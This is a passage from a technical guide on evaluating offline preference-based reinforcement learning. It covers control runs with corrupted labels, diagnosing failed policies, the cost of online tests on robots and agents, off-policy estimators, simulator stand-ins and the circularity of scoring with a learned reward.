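Plain cloning beat P-IQL on Walker medium-expert, and IQL with a negated reward beat P-IQL on Hopper medium-expert. These scores come from different labs and code, so gaps of a few points mean little. Still, a score near 100 on Walker medium-expert is almost no evidence that a method learned from preferences. The medium-replay scores are better evidence, because cloning reaches only 19 and 27 there.

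### Training again with wrong labels

Li and colleagues recommend training with wrong rewards as a routine check. The natural equivalent in preference learning is to corrupt the labels and change nothing else.

Flipping every label is equivalent to negating the reward, because $1 - \operatorname{logistic}(z) = \operatorname{logistic}(-z)$ and so $-\hat r$ fits the flipped labels as well as $\hat r$ fits the originals. If every pair is labelled a tie, the loss is lowest when all the gaps are zero, as they are under a constant reward. Shuffling the labels among the pairs makes each one a coin flip. With many pairs this also leads to a nearly constant reward, but with few pairs a network can memorise the noise and learn something closer to a random reward. Always marking the first segment as the winner has the same effect as shuffling if the order within pairs is random, so it is not a tie control.

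The same corruptions work for direct objectives. Under DPO with shuffled labels, the upward and downward pushes on each response cancel on average at the reference policy, so with many labels the control should stay near that policy. CPL's regulariser prevents this cancellation. If two segments have equal scores and each wins half the time, the loss pushes a segment up with strength $w$ when it wins and down with strength $\lambda w$ when it loses. The average push is $(1-\lambda)w/2$, which is positive for $\lambda = 0.5$. CPL with shuffled labels is therefore roughly behaviour cloning on all the segments.

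The shuffled run also makes it possible to split a policy's improvement into two parts:

$$J_{\text{correct}} - J_{\text{ref}} = \underbrace{(J_{\text{correct}} - J_{\text{shuffled}})}_{\text{information in the labels}} + \underbrace{(J_{\text{shuffled}} - J_{\text{ref}})}_{\text{effect of training itself}}.$$

Suppose the reference policy succeeds 45% of the time, the run with shuffled labels 30% and the run with correct labels 50%. Correct labels add 20 points over shuffled ones, but training itself lowers success by 15, so the trained policy beats the reference by only 5. Reporting just the 20 would make the method look more useful than it is. A cautious rule is to credit the preferences only with the gain over the reference policy or the best wrong-label run, whichever scores higher.

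*OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) ran similar controls on seven MetaWorld tasks, but replaced the rewards instead of the labels. Its two-stage method chooses which segments to compare so that it needs few labels, and it used ten in these experiments. The scores are normalised returns over five seeds.

| Task | Zero | Random | Negated | OPRIDE | Gain over best control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
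| Coffee-push | 7.6 | 5.8 | 0.7 | 59.4 | 51.8 |
| Sweep | 29.0 | 29.0 | 24.9 | 78.5 | 49.5 |
| Push-wall | 81.9 | 80.1 | 17.6 | 102.2 | 20.3 |
| Disassemble | 9.3 | 16.8 | 10.1 | 26.6 | 9.8 |
| Hammer | 38.1 | 46.1 | 22.6 | 50.3 | 4.2 |
| Push | 57.5 | 34.4 | 4.6 | 59.1 | 1.6 |
| Soccer | 33.3 | 41.1 | 44.0 | 45.4 | 1.4 |

The preferences clearly mattered for sweeping. For pushing, OPRIDE scored 59.1, only slightly more than the 57.5 of a policy trained with zero rewards. All four competing methods scored below the zero-reward policy, and the best of them reached 30.7. Using only the negated reward as a control would have been misleading here, because OPRIDE beat that control by more than 54 points.

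The control runs need the same pairs, training steps, tuning effort and rule for choosing a checkpoint as the main run. They also need the same reward normalisation, because when episodes can end early, a constant reward of +1 favours staying up and −1 favours falling quickly. With ten labels, a single shuffle isn't enough, since coin flips get at least seven of the ten right 17% of the time. The researcher can average over several shuffles, and the gain over the controls needs a confidence interval.

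A graded version of the test flips only some of the labels. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) flipped up to 30% of them to test LiRE, a method that sorts segments into ranked lists and trains a reward model on all the pairs the lists imply. On a lever-pulling task, LiRE with 30% noise beat a simpler method with clean labels. This could mean that LiRE is robust to noise or that its policy ignores the labels, and extending the test to 50% would distinguish the two. At 30%, the labels still favor the better segment with log-odds of $\log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$, so plentiful labels still give the right order. At 50% the log-odds are zero, so a method that depends on its labels should lose its advantage.

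### Datasets on which wrong rewards fail

A researcher can also choose data on which a wrong reward doesn't produce a good policy. The LiRE paper introduced new MetaWorld datasets because policies trained with wrong rewards can still score well on D4RL. Its medium-replay data come from the replay buffers of policies that were still learning. Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested their method, APPO, on these datasets, citing as one reason that policies cannot learn the tasks from random or constant rewards.

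Direct methods did poorly on them. With 500 comparisons, the success rates in the LiRE paper average as follows over eight tasks:

| Method | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| IQL with the true reward | 86% |
| LiRE | 75% |
| Simple reward model, then IQL | 40% |
| Inverse Preference Learning | 24% |
| DPPO, the direct method of An and colleagues | 15% |

In the LiRE paper's experiments, Inverse Preference Learning opened the drawer in 19% of episodes, against 62% in the method's original paper with the same number of comparisons. The original dataset included recordings of a noisy expert, which may account for much of the difference. The settings used in the LiRE paper may also have contributed, since settings matter a lot. Kang and Oh got an average of 49% from the simple reward model on the same tasks, nine points more than the LiRE paper reports. DPPO did better than both reward-model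 methods on one task with medium-expert data, closing a box 41% of the time, against 25% for LiRE and 15% for the simple reward model. Neither comparison included CPL.

The choice of tasks still matters within such a benchmark. The simple reward model opened the drawer 98% of the time, so a better method could improve on it by at most two percentage points.

Practice in 2026 is mixed. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* still uses D4RL's medium-expert and medium-replay datasets and the MetaWorld recordings made for CPL, and takes nearly all its labels from the coded reward. Yang, Hu and colleagues built new datasets with only 5% noisy scripted behaviour, whereas all the data in the MetaWorld experiments of Li and colleagues was of that kind. The PreferenceEKF experiments kept D4RL but trained a zero-reward policy on every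 task for comparison. That last approach is the easiest to adopt, because it works on any dataset and shows directly how much the rewards added.

### Four causes of a bad score

When a policy scores badly, four measurements narrow down the cause: the preference loss on held-out pairs, the average log-probability of the preferred behaviour, the true return, and the share of states in the policy's rollouts that lie far from the data.

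To compute it, divide each state variable by its standard deviation in the dataset, and let $d(s)$ be the distance from state $s$ to the nearest recorded state. Then compute $d$ for some recorded episodes that were left out of the search, and take the 95th percentile as a threshold $q$. Over $N$ rollout states,

$$\text{far share} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{t=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[d(s_t) > q\right],$$

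where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. New episodes from the policies that collected the data should have a far share of about 5%. It is important to leave out whole episodes, because neighbouring steps of one episode are nearly identical and would make $q$ far too small. With images, the distance has to use a network's features instead of raw pixels.

| Cause | Held-out preference loss | Log-probability of preferred data | Share of rollout states far from the data | True return |
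|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement off the data | Low, often still falling | Well below its starting value | High | Low, often after an earlier peak |
| Collapse onto common behaviour | Falls early, then flattens | Steady or higher on average, lower for rare behaviour | Low | About what the common behaviour earns |
| Labels that disagree with the coded reward | Low | Steady or higher | Low | Low, or falling as the loss falls |
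| Too little training | Close to its starting value, or still falling quickly | Close to its starting value | Similar to the starting policy's | Similar to the starting policy's |

These are typical patterns, and two causes can occur together. The table also applies only when the training and held-out losses are similar. If the training loss is low and the held-out loss is high, the policy has memorised its training comparisons, and it needs more labels or stronger regularisation instead of more training steps.

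A high far share doesn't prove that displacement caused the failure, because dropping an object can itself put the simulator into a state outside the data. Displacement is a plausible cause if the policy usually leaves the data before anything goes wrong. If it leaves only after the drop, the cause lies earlier. A policy may also leave the data because it found a better route, in which case its return is high.

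Collapse and bad labels look alike in the table. To detect collapse, one can group the comparisons by the kind of behaviour preferred and compute the log-probability for each group. For the tool-choosing policy that stopped using tools, it would have risen for "no tools" and fallen for everything else. To check the labels, one can compute how often the preferred segment also has the higher coded reward, which requires no rollouts. If the labels follow regret, this comparison must include the estimated values of each segment's first and last states, or good labels will appear wrong. A run that scores higher with flipped labels than with the original ones also suggests a label problem, and the first thing to check for is a sign error in the code.

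### A worked example

In this example, which uses illustrative numbers, a researcher clones a policy for the drawer task, then trains it with a DPO-style loss that uses the clone as the reference policy. Each checkpoint runs for 200 episodes, and its success rate is the true score.

| Checkpoint | Held-out preference loss | Log-probability per preferred action | Far share | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
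| Cloned policy | 0.69 | −1.2 | 6% | 45% |
| 50,000 steps | 0.52 | −1.0 | 8% | 58% |
| 200,000 steps | 0.31 | −3.9 | 41% | 22% |

The final policy opens the drawer half as often as the clone, although it has the lowest loss. Too little training can't be the reason, since the loss fell from 0.69 to 0.31 and the policy was better at 50,000 steps. Simple collapse is unlikely because the preferred actions lost probability on average. Bad labels are also unlikely because the coded reward agrees with 93% of the labels. That leaves displacement, which the far share of 41% supports.

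The researcher then checks when the failures begin. In failed episodes, the arm typically moves outside the states covered by the data around step 30, while a successful arm reaches the handle around step 60, so the policy is off course before it can grip anything. Finally, the researcher retrains the policy with a weaker penalty on the rejected segments. If displacement is the cause, the far share should fall and the success rate should recover. If only the far share falls, something else is also wrong.

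The policy at 50,000 steps looks good, but it also needs a control. A policy trained on shuffled labels succeeds 44% of the time at the same step, so the real preferences appear to add 14 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about ±10 for these two policies. Because the researcher picked this checkpoint after seeing its score, the 14-point estimate may be too high, and new episodes are needed to confirm it.

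The diagnosis would change if the last row had shown a log-probability of −0.9 and a far share of 7%, with the same loss and success rate. The policy would then be staying near the data and still failing. Because 93% of the labels agree with the reward, the most likely cause would be collapse. Videos might show the gripper moving to the handle and stopping because most preferred segments end there.

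## When online testing is worth its cost

Comparing the three checkpoints in the drawer example took 600 episodes. A simulator can run those in minutes. On a physical arm, they would take 20 hours at two minutes per episode, including the reset. A policy that has drifted from its training data might also break something.

A test is worth running when the loss it should avoid by catching a bad policy, or the gain it should bring by finding a better one, exceeds the cost of the episodes and any harm they risk. Suppose someone plans to use a trained policy and has a fallback, such as the cloned policy it started from. The test pays if

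$$M\,\big[\,q\,d\,\ell - (1-q)\,f\,g\,\big] > n\,(c + h).$$

On the left, $M$ is the number of times the policy will run after the test. With probability $q$ the policy is worse than the fallback by $\ell$ per episode, and the test detects this with probability $d$. Otherwise the policy is better by $g$ per episode, and the test wrongly rejects it with probability $f$. On the right, each of the $n$ test episodes costs $c$ and causes expected harm $h$.

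In the drawer task, the clone succeeds 45% of the time. Say there is a 20% chance that the new policy has a success rate of 22%, like the displaced checkpoint, and an 80% chance that it has one of 58%. An opened drawer is worth $1 and the policy will run 10,000 times. A small test runs 20 episodes and goes back to the clone if five or fewer succeed. By the binomial formula, this catches the bad policy 73% of the time and rejects the good one 0.3% of the time, so its value is

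$$10{,}000\,\big[\,0.2 \times 0.73 \times 0.23 - 0.8 \times 0.003 \times 0.13\,\big] \approx \$333.$$

If robot time costs $60 an hour, the 20 episodes cost $40, and the test is clearly worth it. A test of 1,570 episodes isn't worth it, because it would cost about $3,140 and even a perfect test is worth only $460 here ($0.2 \times 0.23 \times 10{,}000$). To justify the larger test over the small one, the policy would have to run roughly 240,000 times.

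Harm can cost more than robot time. If one test episode in 200 breaks a $2,000 gripper, $h$ is $10 per episode. That raises the cost of the small test to $240, which is still acceptable, but adds $15,700 to the large one.

Some harms shouldn't be averaged with other outcomes. Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of intensive care, where a wrong dose can kill. There it makes more sense to limit the chance of harm, but showing with 95% confidence that this chance is below 1% takes about 300 episodes without an incident. Running those episodes on patients would expose them to that harm, so the evidence has to come from somewhere else.

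### One test at three prices

Detecting a 5-point difference near 50% success takes about 1,570 episodes per policy. With 500 steps per episode, that is 785,000 steps.

Al-Hafez and colleagues (2026), in *LocoMuJoCo*, measured simulation speeds for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. One CPU process ran 1,126 steps a second, so the test of 1,570 episodes would take just under 12 minutes. Eight processes ran 8,296 steps a second, cutting the time to about a minute and a half. A single graphics card simulating 1,024 copies of the robot ran 185,070 steps a second, so the test would take about six seconds, since the episodes need two batches.

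The measurements used all-zero actions, so they leave out the time a policy needs to compute its actions. On a real robot, the same software took about 2 milliseconds per policy step. At that rate, computing actions one at a time would add 26 minutes, though a graphics card can compute them in batches. Policies that work from images also need time for rendering.

| Setting | Price | 20 episodes | 1,570 episodes |
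|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated humanoid, one CPU process | 1,126 steps per second | 9 seconds | 12 minutes |
| Physical robot | 2 minutes per episode (assumed) | 40 minutes | 52 hours |
| Tool-using language agent | $1.84 per run | $37 | $2,890 |

These figures are for one policy, so comparing two policies doubles them. In the simulator, even the doubled figure is small next to the 10 hours CPL took to train from images, so there is little reason to skip the test.

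Robot arms are also fast to simulate. *GPUSimBench* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) timed a Franka arm in six simulators and measured between 135,000 and 11.1 million physics steps a second. Those speeds require simulating at least 32,768 copies of the arm at once, so a test with 1,570 episodes wouldn't reach them.

The fastest engines can also give different results from the same start. Zhang and colleagues rolled a ball into a stack of 27 cubes, each 2 cm wide, with fixed seeds and all randomisation turned off. In MuJoCo Warp, the engine behind the six-second figure, the cubes' final positions differed by an average of 4.6 cm between parallel copies and 2.2 cm between repeats of the whole run. Such differences don't necessarily bias a success rate, but they make a failure hard to replay and probably weaken the benefit of giving two policies the same start states. MJX, a related engine,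 showed neither kind of variation, but it is slower on the humanoid task and would take about a minute and a half to run the test.

Kapoor and Stroebl (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran language agents 21,730 times on coding, web, science and customer-service tasks for about $40,000, an average of about $1.84 per run. Using data from the same leaderboard, *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) found costs from $0.08 to $32.00 per task on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs to fix. At those prices, 1,570 runs would cost between $126 and about $50,000.

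If no program can score the result, grading adds to the cost. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026), 24 runs cost $14.36, and having a language model grade them once cost between $9.81 and $80.92, depending on the grading system. Grading can therefore cost several times as much as the runs. Stopping runs early saves some of the money. *EarlyEval* (2026) halts a run once a predictor can predict its outcome with high confidence, which cut the number of steps substantially while largely preserving the agents' scores and ranking.

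### How many policies to test

Besides catching bad policies, a test can find a better one among several candidates. The online evaluation budget is the number of policies, $B$, that someone may run in the environment before choosing. If $V_1, \dots, V_B$ are the returns of $B$ policies picked at random from those trained, Kurenkov and Kolesnikov define the expected online performance as

$$\theta_B = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(V_1, \dots, V_B)\big].$$

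One round of training is enough to estimate it for every budget. After training and scoring $N$ policies, sort their returns from lowest, $V_{(1)}$, to highest, $V_{(N)}$. Then

$$\hat\theta_B = \sum_{i=1}^{N} V_{(i)} \left[ \left(\frac{i}{N}\right)^B - \left(\frac{i-1}{N}\right)^B \right],$$

where the bracket is the chance that the best of $B$ draws is the policy in position $i$.

This formula allows the same policy to be drawn twice. The published figures for Hopper seem to come from drawing each policy at most once, since they reach the highest return exactly when $B = N$. Without repeats, the bracket becomes $\binom{i-1}{B-1} / \binom{N}{B}$. For instance, the figures for behaviour cloning imply three policies with returns of about 1,390, 1,813 and 2,179. Their average, 1,794, is the expected return for $B = 1$. For $B = 2$, the best returns in the three possible pairs are 1,813, 2,179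 and 2,179, which average 2,057. Allowing repeats would give 1,969.

| Policies tested | Behaviour cloning | CQL | CQL's gain per extra policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,794 | 1,773 | |
| 2 | 2,057 | 1,954 | 181 |
| 3 | 2,179 | 2,072 | 118 |
| 4 | | 2,161 | 89 |
| 8 | | 2,391 | 58 |
| 15 | | 2,603 | 30 |
| 30 | | 2,832 | 15 |

Someone who can test only one, two or three policies should expect a better result from cloning than from CQL. Even testing four CQL policies gives a slightly worse expected result than testing three cloned ones. A paper that reported only the best result would show CQL far ahead, at 2,832 against 2,179. Cloning had only three settings, so these results don't show how it would do with a larger budget. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov also compared the algorithms with equal numbers of settings on tasks from energy management, finance and industrial control, and cloning was again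 competitive when the budget was small.

The last column shows how quickly extra tests lose value. Suppose each unit of return is worth $10 over the whole time the policy is in use, and a test of 200 robot episodes costs $400. Another test is then worth running if it is expected to add more than 40 units. Going from four policies to eight adds 58 units per test, but going from eight to 15 adds only 30, so it makes sense to stop at around eight.

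Expected online performance measures only the best policy found. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov acknowledge that this limits its use where testing is risky, because the other $B - 1$ policies also have to run, including the worst.

Their calculation also assumes that each test measures a policy's return accurately. In *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) instead count each episode as one test. They train 20 policies with random settings and record many episodes from each. Then they repeatedly draw eight of the policies and simulate a search among them with a bandit algorithm. The algorithm scores each policy by its average return so far plus a bonus that shrinks as the policy is tested more, and it runs the policy with the highest score next. After each episode, the researchers look up the true average return of the policy that the bandit would currently choose.

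More testing sometimes made the choice of policy temporarily worse. On a Hopper dataset, some policies had a lower average return than others but a higher best episode. Jackson and colleagues call these distractor policies. For example, one steady policy might always return 60, while four distractors each return 90 a third of the time and 30 otherwise, for an average of 50. After one episode each of the steady policy and one distractor, the chance of choosing the distractor is 33%. If all five policies are tested, the chance of choosing a distractor is 80% after one episode each and about 27% after ten. A few episodes spread over many policies can therefore lead to a worse choice than the same number spread over two or three.

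Gains per episode also shrink. *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) followed this procedure on a maze task for a simulated four-legged robot. Expected success reached 80% after 35 evaluation episodes, and another 165 episodes raised it only to 84%.

### Estimating return from the recordings

Off-policy evaluation estimates a policy's return from data that other policies collected, without running it. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid Value Estimation for Off-Policy Evaluation and Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe the main approaches. Importance sampling reweights the recorded episodes to make up for the difference between the policies:

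$$\hat J(\pi) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[ \prod_{t} \frac{\pi(a_t^i \mid s_t^i)}{\pi_\beta(a_t^i \mid s_t^i)} \right] R_i.$$

Here $\pi_\beta$ is the policy that collected the data and $R_i$ is the return of episode $i$. An episode that the new policy would produce twice as often as $\pi_\beta$ gets a weight of 2. The estimate is correct on average, but a product of many ratios has high variance. If the squared ratio averages 1.1 at each step, independently of the other steps, the squared weight of a 50-step episode averages $1.1^{50} \approx 117$. A thousand recorded episodes then carry about as much information as nine episodes collected with the new policy. If the episodes have 500 steps, they carry almost none.

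Fitted Q-evaluation instead learns the new policy's value function from the recorded transitions, which gives steadier estimates that can be badly biased. Doubly robust methods combine it with importance sampling. Another approach learns a model of the environment and runs the policy inside it. For this approach, Jin and colleagues quote an error bound whose leading term is

$$\frac{2\gamma R_{\max}\,(2\epsilon_\pi + \epsilon_m)}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

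where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step, $\epsilon_\pi$ measures how far the new policy is from the one that collected the data, and $\epsilon_m$ is the model's error. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99, which makes the effective horizon ten times as long, multiplies the term by about 110. The dependence on $\epsilon_\pi$ is awkward for preference training, because a policy that has drifted from its data is the kind a test most needs to catch, and it is also the kind for which the estimate is least reliable.

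Recent evidence suggests that these estimates are mediocre at ranking policies. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared them with true return on ten tasks. Fitted Q-evaluation had a strong, statistically significant correlation with true return on four tasks, importance sampling and a doubly robust method on one each, and DualDICE, which reweights individual state-action pairs, on none. The paper's own method, TOReL, had such a correlation on six. Fitted Q-evaluation also has its own settings that need online tuning.

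Choosing a policy through small online pilots isn't always better than choosing it from logged data. *JUBILEE* (2026), a simulated debt-collection benchmark, compared the two, and the pilots lost more money per decision. However, none of the differences was statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. The same candidate was also best in all 190 runs, so a rule that always chose it would have made no mistakes.

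All these estimators also need a return for each recorded episode or a reward for each step, and a preference dataset has neither. They can still work if someone has marked which recorded episodes succeeded. If the rewards come from a reward model fitted to the preferences, that model's errors carry over into the estimate.

### Letting early results choose the next test

Active offline policy selection combines the recordings with a small number of real episodes. It uses estimates from the recordings to choose which policy to run first, then uses each result to help choose the next. Konyushkova and colleagues introduced the problem in 2021, and Kurenkov and Kolesnikov treat it as one more way of using an online evaluation budget. They found that no single rule for picking policies from the recordings was best everywhere. They also found that random picks were competitive when the budget was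 small, so starting from a poor estimate may be no better than starting at random.

A simpler adaptive scheme, successive halving, tests every candidate on a few episodes, drops the worse half, and repeats with more episodes per policy. With 16 policies, the first round could use 25 episodes each, and the next three rounds 50, 100 and 200 episodes each for the best eight, four and two. Each round takes 400 episodes, so the total is 1,600. Giving all 16 policies the 375 episodes that each finalist received would take 6,000. The best policy may be dropped by bad luck in the first round, because a success rate near 50% measured over 25 episodes has a standard error of 10 points.

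*Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) replayed several such strategies on recorded runs of software-engineering agents. Successive halving met the study's target for selecting a good, affordable agent at 6.6% of the cost of running every agent on every task. This figure assumes each task's cost is known in advance, which usually isn't true for a new agent.

### Simulators and learned models in place of a robot

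A simulator can also replace a physical robot. The rollout score is then exact for the simulator but only an estimate of real performance, and people usually justify trusting it by showing that simulated and real success rates are correlated. Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, asks how much success rate someone could lose by choosing policies by their simulated scores.

The table gives Viola's results for two kinds of stand-in. SIMPLER is a set of simulated scenes modelled on real robot tests. WorldGym and Ctrl-World are world models, neural networks that learn from recordings to predict what happens after each action. The loss is the best policy's real success rate minus the chosen policy's, in percentage points.

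| Stand-in | Policies, tasks | Correlation | Loss when choosing one policy for all tasks | Average loss when choosing a policy for each task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER, Google robot, matched scenes | 6, 4 | 0.941 | 0 | 1.7 |
| SIMPLER, Google robot, varied scenes | 6, 4 | 0.834 | 8.7 | 19.7 |
| SIMPLER, WidowX robot | 3, 4 | 0.841 | 0 | 4.2 |
| SIMPLER, against a separate set of real trials | 6, 4 | 0.450 | 0 | 41.5 |
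| WorldGym | 3, 17 | 0.785 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Ctrl-World, following instructions | 3, 7 | 0.968 | 0 | 0 |
| Ctrl-World, task success | 3, 7 | 0.832 | 0 | 0.7 |

In six of the seven cases, the policy that scored best on the stand-in was in fact the best overall. This is encouraging, though a random pick among three policies would be right a third of the time. Choosing a policy for each task, as someone with several checkpoints trained for one task must do, went worse in some cases. With SIMPLER, where the correlation was 0.45, the top-scoring policy overall was the best one, but choosing by task still lost 41.5 points per task.

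A high correlation promises less than it seems to. Viola calculates the worst loss that is compatible with a given correlation, and proves that a correlation $r$ over $K$ policies rules out nothing unless

$$1 - r^2 < \frac{2.92}{K}.$$

A correlation of $r = 0.9$ between the stand-in and the true reward rules out nothing once there are 15 or more policies. With 100 checkpoints to choose from, the correlation would have to exceed about 0.985 to guarantee anything. This is because a stand-in can get a high correlation by tracking which tasks are easy, without distinguishing between any two policies. These are worst cases, and Viola notes that a stand-in with random errors would do much better.

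The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which many robot papers already report, is more informative for choices within a task. For each policy on each task, it takes the largest real gap between that policy and any other that the stand-in ranks on the wrong side of it, then averages these gaps. If the stand-in ranks one policy strictly first on every task, the average loss per task from choosing that policy is at most $K/2$ times the MMRV, where $K$ is the number of policies. With five policies and an MMRV of 0.02, the bound is five points.

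A stand-in can go wrong because its physics is inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues built their ball-and-cubes experiment with real wood and steel and compared the final positions with those in simulation. The average mismatch was 2.5 cm in ManiSkill and 5.4 cm in Isaac Lab, two simulators that researchers often use for manipulation. In a third, Madrona, the cubes hardly slowed down and the mismatch was over two metres. Part of the smaller mismatches may come from the friction values, which were approximate. Still, a policy that needs to place a 2 cm cube could succeed in one of these simulators and fail on a real table.

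A learned world model has a different weakness, since it can learn only from what its recordings contain. Pace and colleagues handle this by training several models and penalising behaviour on which they disagree. They use the models to generate episodes for an expert to compare, so their results concern training and don't show how well a world model ranks finished policies. On a simulated sepsis task, their method needed about 225 comparisons to get close to the best possible return, while the best method that compared recorded episodes needed 642. A method with access to the true simulator needed only 75.

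### Why the learned reward can't grade its own policy

When there is no coded reward, scoring the policy's episodes with a reward model fitted to the preferences is a risky substitute. The episodes are real, but the score comes from the same comparisons that trained the policy, so an error in the reward model can raise the score of the behaviour it caused.

Testing a policy against the learned reward is completely circular in the case from Swamy and colleagues where the reward and policy classes match. The directly trained policy then gets the top score on the learned reward plus the entropy bonus, whatever the true reward is. Any other policy scores lower, even if it does better on the true reward.

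Testing against a separate reward model is less circular but has the same problem. In the earlier three-action example, a reward model that overvalued the unseen action could score the bad policy at 4.2 instead of −0.6, and running more episodes would only measure the 4.2 more precisely. For comparisons drawn from recorded data, Pace and colleagues prove a related bound on the loss from reward errors. The bound is proportional to $C_R / \sqrt{N_p}$, where $N_p$ is the number of comparisons and $C_R$ is large when the data cover the best policy poorly. If $C_R$ is ten times as large, the same guarantee requires about 100 times as many comparisons.

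Holding back half of the comparisons to train a second reward model for scoring helps a little. It removes the effect of chance errors in individual labels, but the same behaviour is missing from both halves. The one legitimate use of the learned reward in testing is to detect failed optimisation, which has occurred if the policy scores badly even by the reward it was trained to maximise.

Avoiding this circularity requires new information about what the trained policy does. People can compare its episodes with those of the reference policy, or someone can write a simple scoring rule afterwards. For example, Shin and colleagues used human comparisons to teach a simulated robot to circle a maze counter-clockwise, although no recording showed a complete circuit. Counting completed laps would test that policy fairly without a reward model.

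### From log checks to a full test

The checks that take the least effort use only the training logs and the dataset. They can narrow the candidates to three or four policies, including the reference policy, but they aren't enough to approve one.

When the task runs in a simulator with a coded reward, the full test takes only minutes, so it is the next step. The remaining steps are for physical robots, expensive agents and other settings where each episode takes noticeable time or money.

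There, a simulated or learned substitute for real trials can remove the weakest candidates first, but it should not remove many. In Viola's worst-case calculation, staying within five points of the best policy meant keeping three of the six policies on SIMPLER's matched scenes and four on the varied scenes. Assuming the published success rates are exact, such screening would have saved between 21% and 100% of the real trials in seven of eight robot studies, and none in the eighth.

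Each remaining candidate then runs for about 20 real episodes, with someone ready to stop the robot. That is enough to expose a policy that fails most of the time. Videos of the episodes also show whether the policy reaches states outside the recorded data. Any candidate that does much worse than the reference policy can be dropped.

A larger test is worth running only if the short tests leave the choice open and the choice matters enough to justify the robot time. With four candidates, the short tests take 80 episodes in total, or 2.7 hours. Testing the two best on 200 more episodes each, from new start states, takes another 13 hours and can reliably detect a difference of about 14 points. Testing all four on 1,570 episodes each would detect a difference of 5 points but take 209 hours. If a difference of less than 14 points wouldn't change which policy goes into use, there is no reason to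 spend the extra 193 hours.
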